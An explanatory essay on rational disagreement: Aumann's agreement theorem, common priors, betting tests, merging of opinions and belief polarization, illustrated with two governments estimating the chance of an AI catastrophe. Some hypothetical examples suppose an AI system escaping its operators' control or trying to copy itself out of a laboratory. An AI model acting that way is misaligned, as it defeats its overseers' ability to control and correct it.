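This is true because Bob's replies to any given figure average out to that figure, as in the quantum computer example. As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, the last term is more than δε², so each message raises the average square by more than that amount. The average square cannot exceed 1, because no estimate can, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such increases.

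An exact probability can have endlessly many digits, but Ann and Bob can use much shorter messages. Aaronson showed that a bound of the same form, with a larger constant, still holds if they say only "high", "medium" or "low" relative to what a listener with no private information would estimate.

The probability 1 − δ is calculated from the shared prior, so the bound allows Ann and Bob to keep disagreeing in states whose total prior probability is at most δ. This matters for unlikely disasters, because if two governments share a prior that gives a catastrophe less than a 5% chance, they could satisfy the bound for δ = 0.05 and still disagree in every state that leads to one.

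Like Neeman's bound, Aaronson's limits the difference between two estimates, not their ratio. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe whose chance is estimated at 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100, which would count as close agreement by this measure. They therefore adapted Aaronson's procedure to other measures of disagreement, including Kullback–Leibler divergence, which treats these two estimates as far apart. The amount of communication required still does not depend on how much the parties know.

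Working out what to say in each message is much harder than exchanging the messages. Aaronson designed a procedure that people with limited computing power could use to imitate ideal reasoners, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). That quantity is already 262,144 when ε and δ are both 1/4, and Aaronson concedes that the procedure is not practical.

Two people who have reached agreement can also disagree again as they keep talking. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) examines how long parties with a common prior, who must choose an action together, take to reach an agreement that further discussion would not upset. In some cases the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of different observations each party might have made. With a million possible observations, that means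 on the order of a million rounds of exchanging estimates, whereas a party could identify its actual observation in a single 20-bit message.

### Doing without a common prior

All these results assume a common prior, which Aaronson came to regard as the real weakness of the theory. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a condition on the parties' track records. In its main example, a doctor and a predictive model assess a new patient each day. The doctor can observe things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how the patient reacts to touch, while the model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has met. They take turns giving estimates until they are within ε of each other, and then both learn the true answer.

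The condition is a form of *calibration*, which means that events given a probability of x% happen about x% of the time. Collina and colleagues require each party's replies to be calibrated separately for each figure the other party has just given. Suppose that on many different days, at the same point in the conversation, the doctor says 40% and the model replies 30%. If the model meets the condition, about 30% of those patients turn out to have the disease.

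The condition makes the parties' estimates converge even if neither party has a prior. If 30% of the patients in that group have the disease, the average squared error of the model's 30% is lower than that of the doctor's 40% by exactly 0.1², or 0.01. In the same way, every reply that differs from the previous estimate by more than ε lowers the average squared error by more than ε². Since this error cannot fall below zero, over a long enough series of days the parties come within ε of each other in at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This is the same bound as Aaronson's, except that δ is now a share of actual days instead of a probability under a shared prior.

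Relying on calibration requires a long series of similar cases with known outcomes. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) defines a calibrated party as one whose stated uncertainty is correct in aggregate, over all the instances in which it gives the same forecast. An AI catastrophe this century is a single instance. Its outcome may not be known until 2100, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to update a track record. Even with 1,000 comparable centuries, a government calibrated at 0.1% would expect a catastrophe in only one of them.

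A and B could build a record on smaller questions, such as whether a particular AI system will fail a particular safety test within a year, and they might well come to agree on those. But if each side already has 1,000 resolved forecasts, adding one forecast about the whole century barely changes its calibration, whether the figure is 20% or 0.1%. So the condition barely constrains the estimate they disagree about. Collina and colleagues also derive a guarantee for a single conversation about a single case, but it applies only to parties who share a correct prior.

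Calibrated parties can waste information just as Ann and Bob did with their coins. A follow-up paper, *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), gives a condition that prevents this. Roughly, whenever some rule that uses both parties' information can predict better than a constant guess, at least one party must be able to beat the constant guess at least slightly using only its own information. The two coins fail this condition because each is useless without the other, even though seeing both settles the question. When the condition holds, parties who exchange only predictions can do as well as the best of a chosen set of rules that use all their information. In the version that needs no prior, they again learn the true outcome after every case.

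Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, assumes neither a common prior nor a track record, and obtains a much higher bound on the number of messages. For two parties and one question, the bound is of the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states. When ε and δ are both 1/4, the second term is only 256. But if the state of the world consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, D is just over a million, and every further fact doubles it. Nayebi also finds that limited computing power and noisy messages slow agreement exponentially.

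He assumes the parties are cooperative as well as rational, and part of his proof shows that they can very probably find a common prior however far apart they start. A government confident in its own prior would first need a reason to give it up.

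## Whether rational parties must share a prior

A government would have such a reason if John Harsanyi was right that people's probabilities should differ only because they have learned different things. Economists call this the *Harsanyi doctrine*, or the common prior assumption. It implies that A's 20% and B's 0.1% cannot both be reasonable if the two governments have seen the same evidence.

### The argument for a common prior

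Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defended the common prior assumption by contrasting probabilities with tastes. It would be silly to call someone's liking for tea biased, but people do criticise each other for wishful thinking. They also ask experts how likely things are, but not what to like. So probability estimates, unlike tastes, can be better or worse founded.

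Aumann thought that estimates should rest on information, so people may reasonably disagree if they have learned different things, but not if they have always received exactly the same information. If governments A and B lost everything they had each learned, they would have the same information, namely none, so they should agree on the probability of every event. Those probabilities are the common prior, and the governments' current estimates should follow from it by Bayes' rule.

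Aumann also had a practical reason for assuming a common prior. Most economic theory about private information assumes one, and many of its results become vague without it. He gives the example of a game in which one player wins whatever the other loses. Each player has a safe move. If both play it, the winner takes 1 from the loser. If neither does, the winner takes 9, and who wins depends on whether their moves match. With a common prior, rational players choose the safe moves. With different priors, each can be two-thirds sure of winning the 9, so each expects to gain 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3. Aumann objected that allowing this hides the players' conflict of interest. His objection explains why the assumption is useful to economists, but it doesn't show that two people with different priors are irrational.

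### Objections to the doctrine

Aumann said that the common prior was the only part of his model that did not follow from the Bayesian approach. He was building on the work of the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived a person's probabilities and utilities (how much she values each outcome) from her choices. Nothing in Savage's derivation connects one person's probabilities with another's. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Stephen Morris asked why economists accepted personal utilities but not personal probabilities.

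A subjective Bayesian can agree with Aumann that wishful thinking is a fault and that expert advice is worth having. She only has to deny that avoiding such faults leaves a single acceptable prior. Philosophers discuss the same issue as the *Uniqueness Thesis*, which Lederman defines as the claim that a given body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to any proposition. Aumann speculated that Savage might have accepted the common prior as an extra axiom, because Savage had said he would welcome any standards of reasonable judgement he had overlooked. But Savage never formally considered more than one decision-maker at a time.

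Morris also argued from experience that apparently rational people seem to disagree publicly all the time, which would be impossible if they shared priors. Lederman's counterexamples weaken this argument. He adds that Aumann's reasoning supports only the claim that rational people share a prior, and gives no reason to think they know which prior it is. A defender of the doctrine could instead call people who disagree irrational, but that standard would exclude Lederman's examples, scientists who have debated for decades and jurors after a long trial, and it is hard to see who would meet it.

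In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Faruk Gul (1998) questioned whether the common prior assumption has a clear meaning. A and B were never at a stage where they had no information, because anyone old enough to estimate a probability already has years of experience. The states in Aumann's model may therefore be only a way of writing down what each party now believes about the world and about the other party's beliefs. Gul argued that, on this interpretation, the prior stage is meaningless, and so is the claim that the parties agreed at that stage. He considered the alternative, treating the prior stage as real, "distinctively non-Bayesian".

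Aumann answered in the same year with *Common Priors: A Reply to Gul*. In a passage that Lederman quotes, he repeats that differences in probabilities should reflect only differences in information. This principle is harder to apply to A and B than to two students who have read the same book, because someone would have to work out what A and B would have believed in a situation they were never in.

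### The betting test

A common prior can be defined in terms of bets, without a prior stage. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that a new AI model will fail a safety test, while Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. Neither has private information, and both figures are common knowledge. They agree that Bob will pay Ann $100 if the model fails, and Ann will pay Bob $50 if it passes.

Ann's expected gain = 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $50 = $40

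Bob's expected gain = 0.8 × $50 − 0.2 × $100 = $20

It is common knowledge that both expect to win. *Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011) gives the range of stake ratios that makes this possible. Ann's stake divided by Bob's, here 1/2, must lie between Bob's odds of failure (1/4) and Ann's (3/2). Their expected gains add up to the difference between their estimates multiplied by the total stakes, or 0.4 × $150 = $60. If Ann and Bob had the same prior, the sum would be zero, and they could not both expect to win.

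It is also true for any finite set of states that two people's beliefs fit a common prior exactly when it cannot be common knowledge that both expect to gain from the same bet. Ziv Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* (2013) credits the first proof to Morris and the most accessible one to Dov Samet. Yossi Feinberg independently proved a version that covers some infinite sets of states, but Hellman's *Countable spaces and common priors* (2013) shows that the result holds only in part when the states form an infinite list.

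Aumann's averaging argument proves that a common prior rules out such bets. The converse, that such a bet exists whenever there is no common prior, follows from comparing the priors that could have led to each person's current beliefs. Ann's beliefs fix how she divides probability among the states within each cell of her partition, but not how likely she thought each cell was before she got her information. Many priors are therefore possible for her, as is any mixture of two of them. The same is true for Bob. If the two sets of possible priors overlap, any prior in the overlap is a common prior. If they don't, a flat surface fits between them, and its slope determines how much a bet should pay in each state for both people to expect a gain.

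Sometimes the bet has to be more complicated than a wager on a single event. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) discusses an example of Gul's that amounts to the following. Ann knows whether it is raining. Bob doesn't, and his estimate of the chance of rain is either 40% or 50%. Whatever the weather, Ann thinks the two estimates are equally likely. If Bob's estimate is unrelated to the weather, as Ann believes, rain should be just as likely when his estimate is 40% as when it is 50%, so no common prior fits both people's beliefs.

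There is still no event, apart from trivial ones, for which both people's probabilities are common knowledge, so Aumann's theorem does not reveal any conflict. But consider a ticket with these payments:

| Weather | Bob's estimate is 40% | Bob's estimate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | $0 | $22 |
| No rain | $20 | $2 |

Ann values the ticket at $11 whether or not it is raining, because $11 is halfway between $0 and $22 and also halfway between $2 and $20. Bob values it at $12, which is both 60% of $20 and halfway between $2 and $22. If Ann sells him the ticket for $11.50, it is common knowledge that both expect to gain.

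### Why private information should stop a bet

Ann and Bob could bet on the safety test because neither thought the other had private information. Suppose instead that both had started at 40%, and private reports had moved Ann to 60% and Bob to 20%. Lehrer and Samet explain that agreeing to bet reveals information, just as announcing an estimate does. Ann and Bob would therefore revise their estimates until they were equal, and then one of them would refuse to bet.

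Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied the same reasoning to markets in their *no-trade theorem* of 1982. If traders share a prior and have already made every trade that would benefit them all, then private information that some of them later receive cannot alone make it common knowledge that everyone wants to trade again. Real traders do trade because they have different opinions about what a share is worth, so either they don't all share a prior or they don't all reason in this way.

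A and B could apply the test to themselves. If B has heard A's reasons and would still sell A a ticket on catastrophe for $10, and A would still buy it, private information is less likely to explain the gap between their estimates.

But the test depends on common knowledge. Lipman (1995), in *Approximately Common Priors*, showed that when people have different priors but agree on which states are possible, a model with a common prior can reproduce their beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to any finite level. So even if A and B were sure of each other's estimates to the hundredth level, that would not prove that they lacked a common prior.

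### Agreement without a shared past

The betting test uses only people's current beliefs. Hellman illustrates this with an example that can be restated as another card game. Ann initially gives cards 1 to 6 a probability of 1/9 each, and cards 7 and 8 a probability of 1/6 each. Bob gives cards 1 to 4 a probability of 1/16 each, and cards 5 to 8 a probability of 3/16 each. The dealer then tells Ann whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–8, and tells Bob whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8.

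Each now thinks all the cards in their cell are equally likely. They would have the same beliefs if they had both started by giving every card a probability of 1/8. So even though their original priors were different, it cannot be common knowledge that both expect to gain from a bet. Hellman concludes that it is better to ignore the priors people actually started with and ask which priors fit their current beliefs.

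Bonanno and Nehring also answer Gul this way. They take a common prior to mean, essentially, that two people do not agree to disagree about any aspect of their beliefs, including the expected value of something like the rain ticket. The assumption then has a clear meaning even if there was never a prior stage. But it no longer gives an independent reason to expect agreement, because A and B would have to find out whether they agree before they could establish that they share a prior.

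### Almost common priors

Hellman showed that economists exaggerate when they defend the common prior on the grounds that almost anything could happen without it. His *prior distance*, δ, compares the closest pair of priors in which one fits Ann's current beliefs and the other fits Bob's. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two priors assign to each state. In the safety test example, the priors differ by 0.4 on "fail" and by 0.4 on "pass", so δ is 0.4.

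Hellman proved that if two estimates of an event are common knowledge, they cannot differ by more than δ, a measure of how far the parties are from having a common prior. Similarly, if nobody can win or lose more than $1 on a bet, it cannot be common knowledge that each side expects to gain more than δ dollars. If δ were one in a billion, the stakes would have to be about a billion dollars before it could be common knowledge that each side expects to gain a dollar. When the parties have a common prior, δ is zero and Aumann's result follows. For A and B's estimates to be common knowledge, δ would have to be at least 0.199, so a slight difference in priors could not explain their disagreement.

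People with nearly identical priors can still disagree sharply after a public event. Bach and Perea give a simple case in *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs*. Suppose Ann and Bob both think there is a 99.9% chance that no AI system will escape its operators' control this decade. Ann is certain that if one did escape, the operators would shut it down in time, while Bob is certain they would not. Their priors differ by at most 0.1 percentage points on any event.

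Then a system escapes, and everyone hears about it. Ann now gives a shutdown a probability of 1, Bob gives it 0, and both figures are common knowledge. This is consistent with Hellman's bound, because δ has to be measured over the states still possible after the public news, and there it is 1. So two governments could agree almost exactly on how unlikely an accident is without noticing that they would completely disagree about what to do after one.

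### Where a prior comes from

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Robin Hanson (2006) argues for common priors by asking how people come to have their priors. Suppose someone firmly believes that fleas sing, then learns that she believes it because experimenters altered her brain. It seems irrational for her to keep the belief. He suggests that it might also be irrational to be more optimistic than your sister just because you inherited different genes.

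Aumann's model cannot represent such doubts, because everyone in it knows everyone's prior from the start. Hanson therefore added an imaginary earlier standpoint, from which a person does not yet know which prior she or anyone else will get. Her probabilities at this standpoint are her *pre-prior*. He then proposed a condition that he called *pre-rationality*:

pre-prior probability of an event, given everyone's priors = own prior probability of the event

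Under Hanson's condition, a person's prior should be what she would believe if she started from an earlier standpoint, her pre-prior, and then learned which prior each person had received. Hanson did not assume that different people have the same pre-prior. The condition only requires each person's own beliefs to be consistent.

He applied it to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. The first puts the probability at 70% and the second at 30%. Suppose the first also believes that nature could have swapped their priors, and that the swap would have had nothing to do with the size of the universe. From the earlier standpoint, an infinite universe is then equally likely with or without the swap. This contradicts pre-rationality, which requires the probability to be 70% if the first astronomer has his actual prior and 30% if he has his colleague's.

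To keep his 70%, he must believe that he was more likely to receive a prior favouring an infinite universe if the universe really was infinite. He must also believe that his colleague's prior gives no further information once his own is known. Hanson found little in science to support such beliefs. The rules of genetic inheritance, for example, treat siblings alike, and a person's chance of inheriting a gene for optimism does not depend on whether optimism is justified.

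The same question arises for analysts with different training. Suppose Clara trained at an institute that investigates industrial accidents, and David at one that forecasts economic growth. Both have since read the same files on AI, but Clara puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and David puts it at 1%.

If a lottery had assigned Clara and David to their institutes, they would be in the same position as the astronomers. Clara would have to admit that a different draw would have led her to estimate 1%, and that the draw had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. Pre-rationality would rule out her keeping 20% while David kept 1%, but it would not determine which figure they should adopt.

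Clara more likely chose her institute, perhaps because its graduates had a good forecasting record. That record would be a reason to trust her training, but it is also evidence she can show David. Hanson makes a similar point about children who learn their outlook from adults. If some children get more information from what they see, they differ from the others in information, not in priors.

Some of that information may be hard to pass on. Patrick Suppes complained in *Where do Bayesian priors come from* that writers on the foundations of probability had almost entirely neglected how much past experience makes people's priors differ. Clara may have studied hundreds of accidents and forgotten most of the details, though they still affect her estimates. What looks like an unusual prior would then be mostly old evidence she can no longer list. The Harsanyi doctrine would allow her and David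 to differ, but they would find it hard to reach agreement by sharing evidence. Government departments probably have the same difficulty when the officials who read the original reports have retired.

Clara could also reject pre-rationality. Nobody has ever held beliefs from Hanson's earlier standpoint, so Gul's objection to the prior stage seems to apply too. Hanson acknowledged that these beliefs are counterfactual. He also noted that people learn about genes and education only during their lives, and showed that his results still hold if the condition accounts for such background knowledge. But this will not persuade someone who sees no reason to follow the beliefs of an imaginary earlier self.

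A subjective Bayesian might add that Clara has to judge her education by her own prior, since she has no other. Judged by that prior, her training brought her closer to the truth and David's did not. This position is consistent, but David can defend his 1% in the same way. The person who believes that fleas sing can do so too, and she would have to conclude that the experimenters had happened to give her a true belief.

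## What shared evidence does to different priors

Clara and David may never persuade each other to change their priors, but they could wait for new evidence. If both keep seeing the same evidence, it might eventually outweigh whatever priors they started with.

### Merging of opinions

In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people with different priors come to make the same forecasts if they agree on what is possible and see the same endless stream of evidence. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* points out, Aumann's theorem covers the reverse case, in which people share a prior but have private information.

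For two people, Ann and Bob, the conditions are:

- Both see every observation, and the observations never stop.
- Both update by Bayes' rule, and each always has a definite forecast of everything still to come.
- Their probabilities are *countably additive*, meaning that the usual rule for adding the probabilities of mutually exclusive events also works for an endless list of events.
- Neither gives a probability of zero to anything the other considers possible. Mathematicians call this *absolute continuity*. It applies to claims about the whole endless stream as well as to the next few observations.

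*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines the *total variation distance* between two people's beliefs as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Under these conditions, this distance between Ann's and Bob's forecasts shrinks to zero.

The proof compares how well Ann and Bob have predicted the evidence so far by dividing the probability Ann originally gave to everything they have seen by the probability Bob gave it. If they agree on what is possible, both can be certain that this ratio will settle at some positive number. Once it has settled, new observations can barely change it, so Ann and Bob must be giving nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

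People can agree that every finite run of evidence is possible and still disagree about what is possible in the long run. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin is fair, and Bob is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both accept that any finite run of heads and tails could happen, so no run proves either of them wrong. But each gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads that the other expects, and they will keep forecasting 50% and 60% forever. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, and *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that merging typically fails unless people's beliefs meet some substantive restriction of this sort.

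The theorem also describes only what the two people themselves should expect. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) explains that, on a Bayesian interpretation, a forecaster who meets the condition believes the two sets of forecasts will converge. If Bob allows for everything Ann considers possible, but Ann rules out some things Bob does not, Ann can be certain that the forecasts will converge and Bob cannot.

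Merging can be slow even when nobody is dogmatic. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads about 11% of the time and an optimist who expects about 89%, though both are open to any other share. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart, but their probabilities that the long-run share of heads is above roughly 64% still differ by 23 points. QuantEcon estimates that it would take about 14,000 tosses to reduce this difference to 5 points. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply to this coin, because both people gave a probability of zero to a share of exactly 65%, so QuantEcon uses a different theorem to show that they merge.

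### The same evidence for governments A and B

Governments A and B start at 20% and 0.1%. Suppose they see the same evidence of danger and agree on its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then gives the following estimates:

| Likelihood ratio | A's estimate | B's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 1.0% | 70.4 |
| 63 | 94.0% | 5.9% | 88.1 |
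| 1,000 | 99.6% | 50.0% | 49.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9996% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

With a ratio of 10, both governments raise their estimates, but the gap between them more than triples. The gap is widest at a ratio of about 63 and narrows at higher ratios. An observer who saw A's estimate rise by 51 percentage points and B's by less than one might accuse B of ignoring the evidence, although both governments multiplied their odds by exactly 10.

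The ratio of their odds never changes. If L is the likelihood ratio, then:

A's odds ÷ B's odds = (L × 1/4) ÷ (L × 1/999) = 999/4, or about 250

L cancels out, so evidence that both sides read the same way cannot reduce the factor of 250 between their odds. Very strong evidence still brings their percentages together, because 99.9% and 99.9996% are nearly the same number. That is enough agreement for most decisions, since both governments would treat the catastrophe as practically certain.

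### Reading one incident in opposite ways

A and B may disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose an AI system tries to copy itself out of a laboratory, and the laboratory stops it. A takes the attempt as a sign of danger and gives it a ratio of 4. B takes the successful response as a sign that safeguards work and gives it a ratio of 1/2. A's odds rise from 1/4 to 1, an estimate of 50%. B's odds fall from 1/999 to 1/1,998, an estimate of 0.05%. The ratio of their odds grows from about 250 to about 2,000.

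Psychologists call it *belief polarization* when people with opposing views both become more confident after seeing the same evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this can follow from Bayes' rule, though many have treated it as plainly irrational. In its example, two spectators see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both can tell that white is winning. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other believes Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is.

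If the evidence depended only on the hypothesis, and both people agreed on how likely the evidence was if the hypothesis were true and if it were false, they would have the same likelihood ratio and have to move in the same direction. They can move apart when the evidence also depends on another fact, such as who has the white pieces, and they have different beliefs about that fact.

Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1991 experiment by Scott Plous that closely resembles the case of A and B. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have had a "fault-tolerant" view, on which breakdowns are inevitable but operators usually contain them. Opponents may have had a "fault-free"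 view, on which any breakdown is dangerous.

A and B's likelihood ratios can come from the same two views. Suppose the governments agree on the chance that a given year brings an incident that is caught in time:

| | If a catastrophe is coming | If no catastrophe is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-free view is right | 70% | 0% |
| Fault-tolerant view is right | 20% | 75% |

The 20% is low because, on the fault-tolerant view, safeguards in a world heading for catastrophe would often fail to catch the problem. A gives the fault-free view a probability of 80%, and B gives it 20%. For A, the probability of the incident is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% if a catastrophe is coming and 0.2 × 75% = 15% if not, a ratio of 4. For B, the figures are 30% and 60%, a ratio of 1/2. The incident therefore raises A's estimate of the risk and lowers B's, even though they agree on every number in the table and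 both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

Mixed evidence can have the same effect. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both groups became more confident in their original views. Jern and colleagues show how this could happen if each person thinks that most experts disagree with her and that researchers tend to find what they expect. She can then partly dismiss the study that contradicts her. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, someone who starts 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime rises to about 88%, and someone who starts at 20% falls to about 12%.

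Jern and colleagues present these explanations as plausible and say the experiments cannot rule them out, but the participants may simply have been biased. When they generated probabilities at random for the kinds of model that permit polarization, polarization occurred in about 5% to 12% of cases.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is even harder to interpret. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) discuss American polls taken before and after the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. The share who believed Ford rose from 32% to 45%, the share who believed Kavanaugh rose from 26% to 33%, and the undecided share fell from 42% to 22%. Afterwards, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The hearing did not bring the public into agreement, but we cannot tell from the polls whether people had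 updated correctly from different background beliefs. Many of those who took a side had also been undecided before, so they were not strengthening a view they already held.

Freeborn and colleagues also describe a result that helps to reconcile polarization with merging. Shared evidence can bring two people's beliefs closer together as a whole while driving them apart on the question they care about. Before the incident, A and B disagreed most over whether the fault-tolerant view is right and no catastrophe is coming, a combination A put at 16% and B at 80%. Afterward, A put it at 50% and B at 99.95%, so the largest difference between them shrank from 64 points to about 50, even though their difference on catastrophe alone grew from 20 points to about 50.

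This explanation cannot excuse every shift in opinion. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* presents the objection that standard Bayesians cannot predict which way their own opinions will shift, whereas real people often can. In the example, A sees a 24% chance of an incident that would raise its estimate to 50%. If the year passes without one, its estimate falls to about 10.5%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is A's current estimate of 20%. If A's officials expected to be more alarmed a year from now whatever happened, they should be more alarmed already. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can be rational, but only if we drop some of the standard Bayesian assumptions.

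### When endless evidence is not enough

If caught incidents continued, A would gradually learn how to interpret them. They are slightly more likely if the fault-tolerant view is right and no catastrophe is coming (75%) than if the fault-free view is right and one is coming (70%). If one occurred every year, and the years were otherwise independent, A's estimate would return to about 20% after twenty years. The polarization in this example is therefore temporary, but long-lasting.

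The economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that disagreement can also be permanent. Suppose regulators run the same test on one AI system after another, and each test gives a warning or a pass. If A and B were certain that 75% of tests give warnings when AI is dangerous and 25% when it is safe, both would eventually learn from the share of warnings whether AI is dangerous.

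Now suppose A and B are slightly unsure how often the test gives warnings. A expects them in 76% of tests if AI is dangerous and 24% if it is safe, while B expects 74% and 26%. Each is about 99% sure that the true share is within half a percentage point of their own figure. They give the remaining 1% to the possibility that the test is useless, in which case the share could be anything, whether or not AI is dangerous.

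After many thousands of tests, the share of warnings settles at 76%. A becomes almost certain that AI is dangerous. But B expected a share close to 74% or 26%, so it concludes that the test is useless and returns to its prior of 0.1%. If the share had settled at 74%, A would have stayed at 20% and B would have moved to about 91%. Before testing starts, each government can therefore be nearly certain that it will learn the truth and that the other will not.

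This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins' theorem, which is about forecasts of the evidence. Both governments now forecast warnings in 76% of future tests, but they disagree about what the warnings mean, and the test results cannot settle that.

B has seen more warnings than it expected dangerous AI to produce, so its reaction may look perverse. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this kind of reasoning with the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and at three sites it is close to proof. But if the inspectors found residue in every building in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

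The example with 76% and 74% uses beliefs chosen to produce disagreement. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that such beliefs always exist, however people read the signals and however small their uncertainty about that reading. With these beliefs, both people are almost sure that they will end up far apart. Whether a more natural kind of uncertainty has this effect depends on how quickly a person's probabilities fall as the share of warnings moves away from what she expected.

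Suppose A expects warnings in 80% of tests if AI is dangerous, while B expects them in 70% if it is dangerous and 30% if it is safe. The share of tests that produce warnings settles at 80%, which is 10 points above B's forecast for dangerous AI and 50 points above B's forecast for safe AI. If B's probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an error of 10 points is about 160,000 times as likely as an error of 50. This ratio grows as the curve narrows, so B ends up agreeing with A that AI is dangerous.

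But B's probabilities might have *fat tails*, which fall much more slowly. If they fall with the square of the distance, an error five times as large is only 25 times less likely, however narrow the distribution is. Even after endless tests, B moves only from 0.1% to 2.4%, while A is practically certain. The disagreement would be smaller if their expectations were closer. With 76% and 74%, the ratio would be 625, and B would reach about 38%.

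Acemoglu and colleagues found that agreement is fragile when the tails are fat, falling as a power of the distance, as they do here, but survives when they fall exponentially or faster, as in a bell curve. They note that fat tails arise naturally when people are unsure of their own model, for instance when they don't know how wide the bell curve should be. Governments interpreting new tests on new kinds of AI system would probably be unsure in this way.

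The disagreement can take a long time to appear. A few dozen tests can show whether warnings are common or rare, but they cannot distinguish 74% from 76%, and A and B interpret common or rare warnings in much the same way. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that if the uncertainty is small enough, two people's estimates will become close and stay close for any chosen length of time before they separate. In one of their examples, people know the relevant frequencies to about three decimal places, and their expected disagreement begins to grow rapidly only after about 30 observations.

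### One catastrophe and few observations

A and B are unlikely to see enough evidence for either merging or permanent disagreement to matter much. The theorem has no time limit, but their question is about this century and closes in 2100. Suppose they agree that each new incident is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and that the incidents are independent. They would need 17 incidents to bring their estimates within one percentage point of each other, both above 99%. If the news were reassuring instead, with each piece half as likely if a catastrophe is coming, five pieces would be enough, because A's estimate would fall below 1%, where B's already is. Either number could be hard to reach if most incidents involve similar systems from the same few laboratories, since those incidents would not be independent.

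A and B also have no track record of how often failed safety tests end in catastrophe, because that outcome does not repeat. They could agree completely on the number of incidents next year and still interpret them in opposite ways.

They do observe that no catastrophe has happened each year, but this is weak evidence. Suppose 75 years remain in the century and a catastrophe, if one is coming, is equally likely in each. One quiet year then has a likelihood ratio of 74/75 and lowers A's estimate from 20% to 19.8%. Ten quiet years lower it to 17.8%. If the danger is concentrated in later decades, when AI systems may be more powerful, the early quiet years are even weaker evidence.

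A and B could learn more from near misses, but these are easy to misread. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) define a near miss as an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. They found that when people think of such events as disasters that did not occur, they underestimate the danger the next time and take greater risks. B's ratio of 1/2 for the AI incident is reasonable only if the safeguards stopped the system. If investigators found that the system was stopped only because an engineer happened to look at the right screen that evening, B would have little reason to feel reassured.

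## Disagreement between reasoners who know they make mistakes

Two analysts, Eva and Felix, read the same dossier on an AI project. Eva puts the chance of a serious accident at 40%, and Felix puts it at 5%. If they share a prior and know nothing about the project beyond the dossier, at least one of them has made a mistake.

Each could accuse the other of one of the systematic biases Aumann mentioned. But Eva knows she makes mistakes too, so she needs some reason to believe that this mistake is his.

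### Imperfect Bayesians

*For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (Hanson, 2003) is about people who want to follow Bayes' rule but cannot do all the calculations. Such a person's estimate is the one an ideal reasoner would reach from the same information, plus an error that may vary with the state of the world.

Hanson's thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, gives an earlier version of the argument and states its conditions in full. The two people share a prior, and it is close to common knowledge that they disagree. Each thinks her own errors average about zero, since she would otherwise correct for them. At least one of them also sees what this implies about the other's errors.

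The implication is easiest to see if both can tell exactly when they disagree. Take all the states in which Eva and Felix would both know that she says 40% and he says 5%. Let m be the probability of an accident across those states, calculated from their shared prior. Then:

Eva's average error = 40% − m

Felix's average error = 5% − m

Eva's and Felix's average errors differ by 35 percentage points whatever m is, so they cannot both be zero. If Eva trusts herself, she must think that m is 40% and that Felix's estimates are on average 35 points too low. If Felix trusts himself, he must think that m is 5% and that his average error is zero. So they disagree about Felix's average error as well as about the accident.

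But m depends only on the shared prior and is the same number in every state, so nothing Eva or Felix could learn about the project is relevant to it. Hanson compares this with two people who use different approximations of π, such as 3.14 and 22/7. He concludes that lasting disagreements between people like Eva and Felix come from different priors or different calculations, not from different information.

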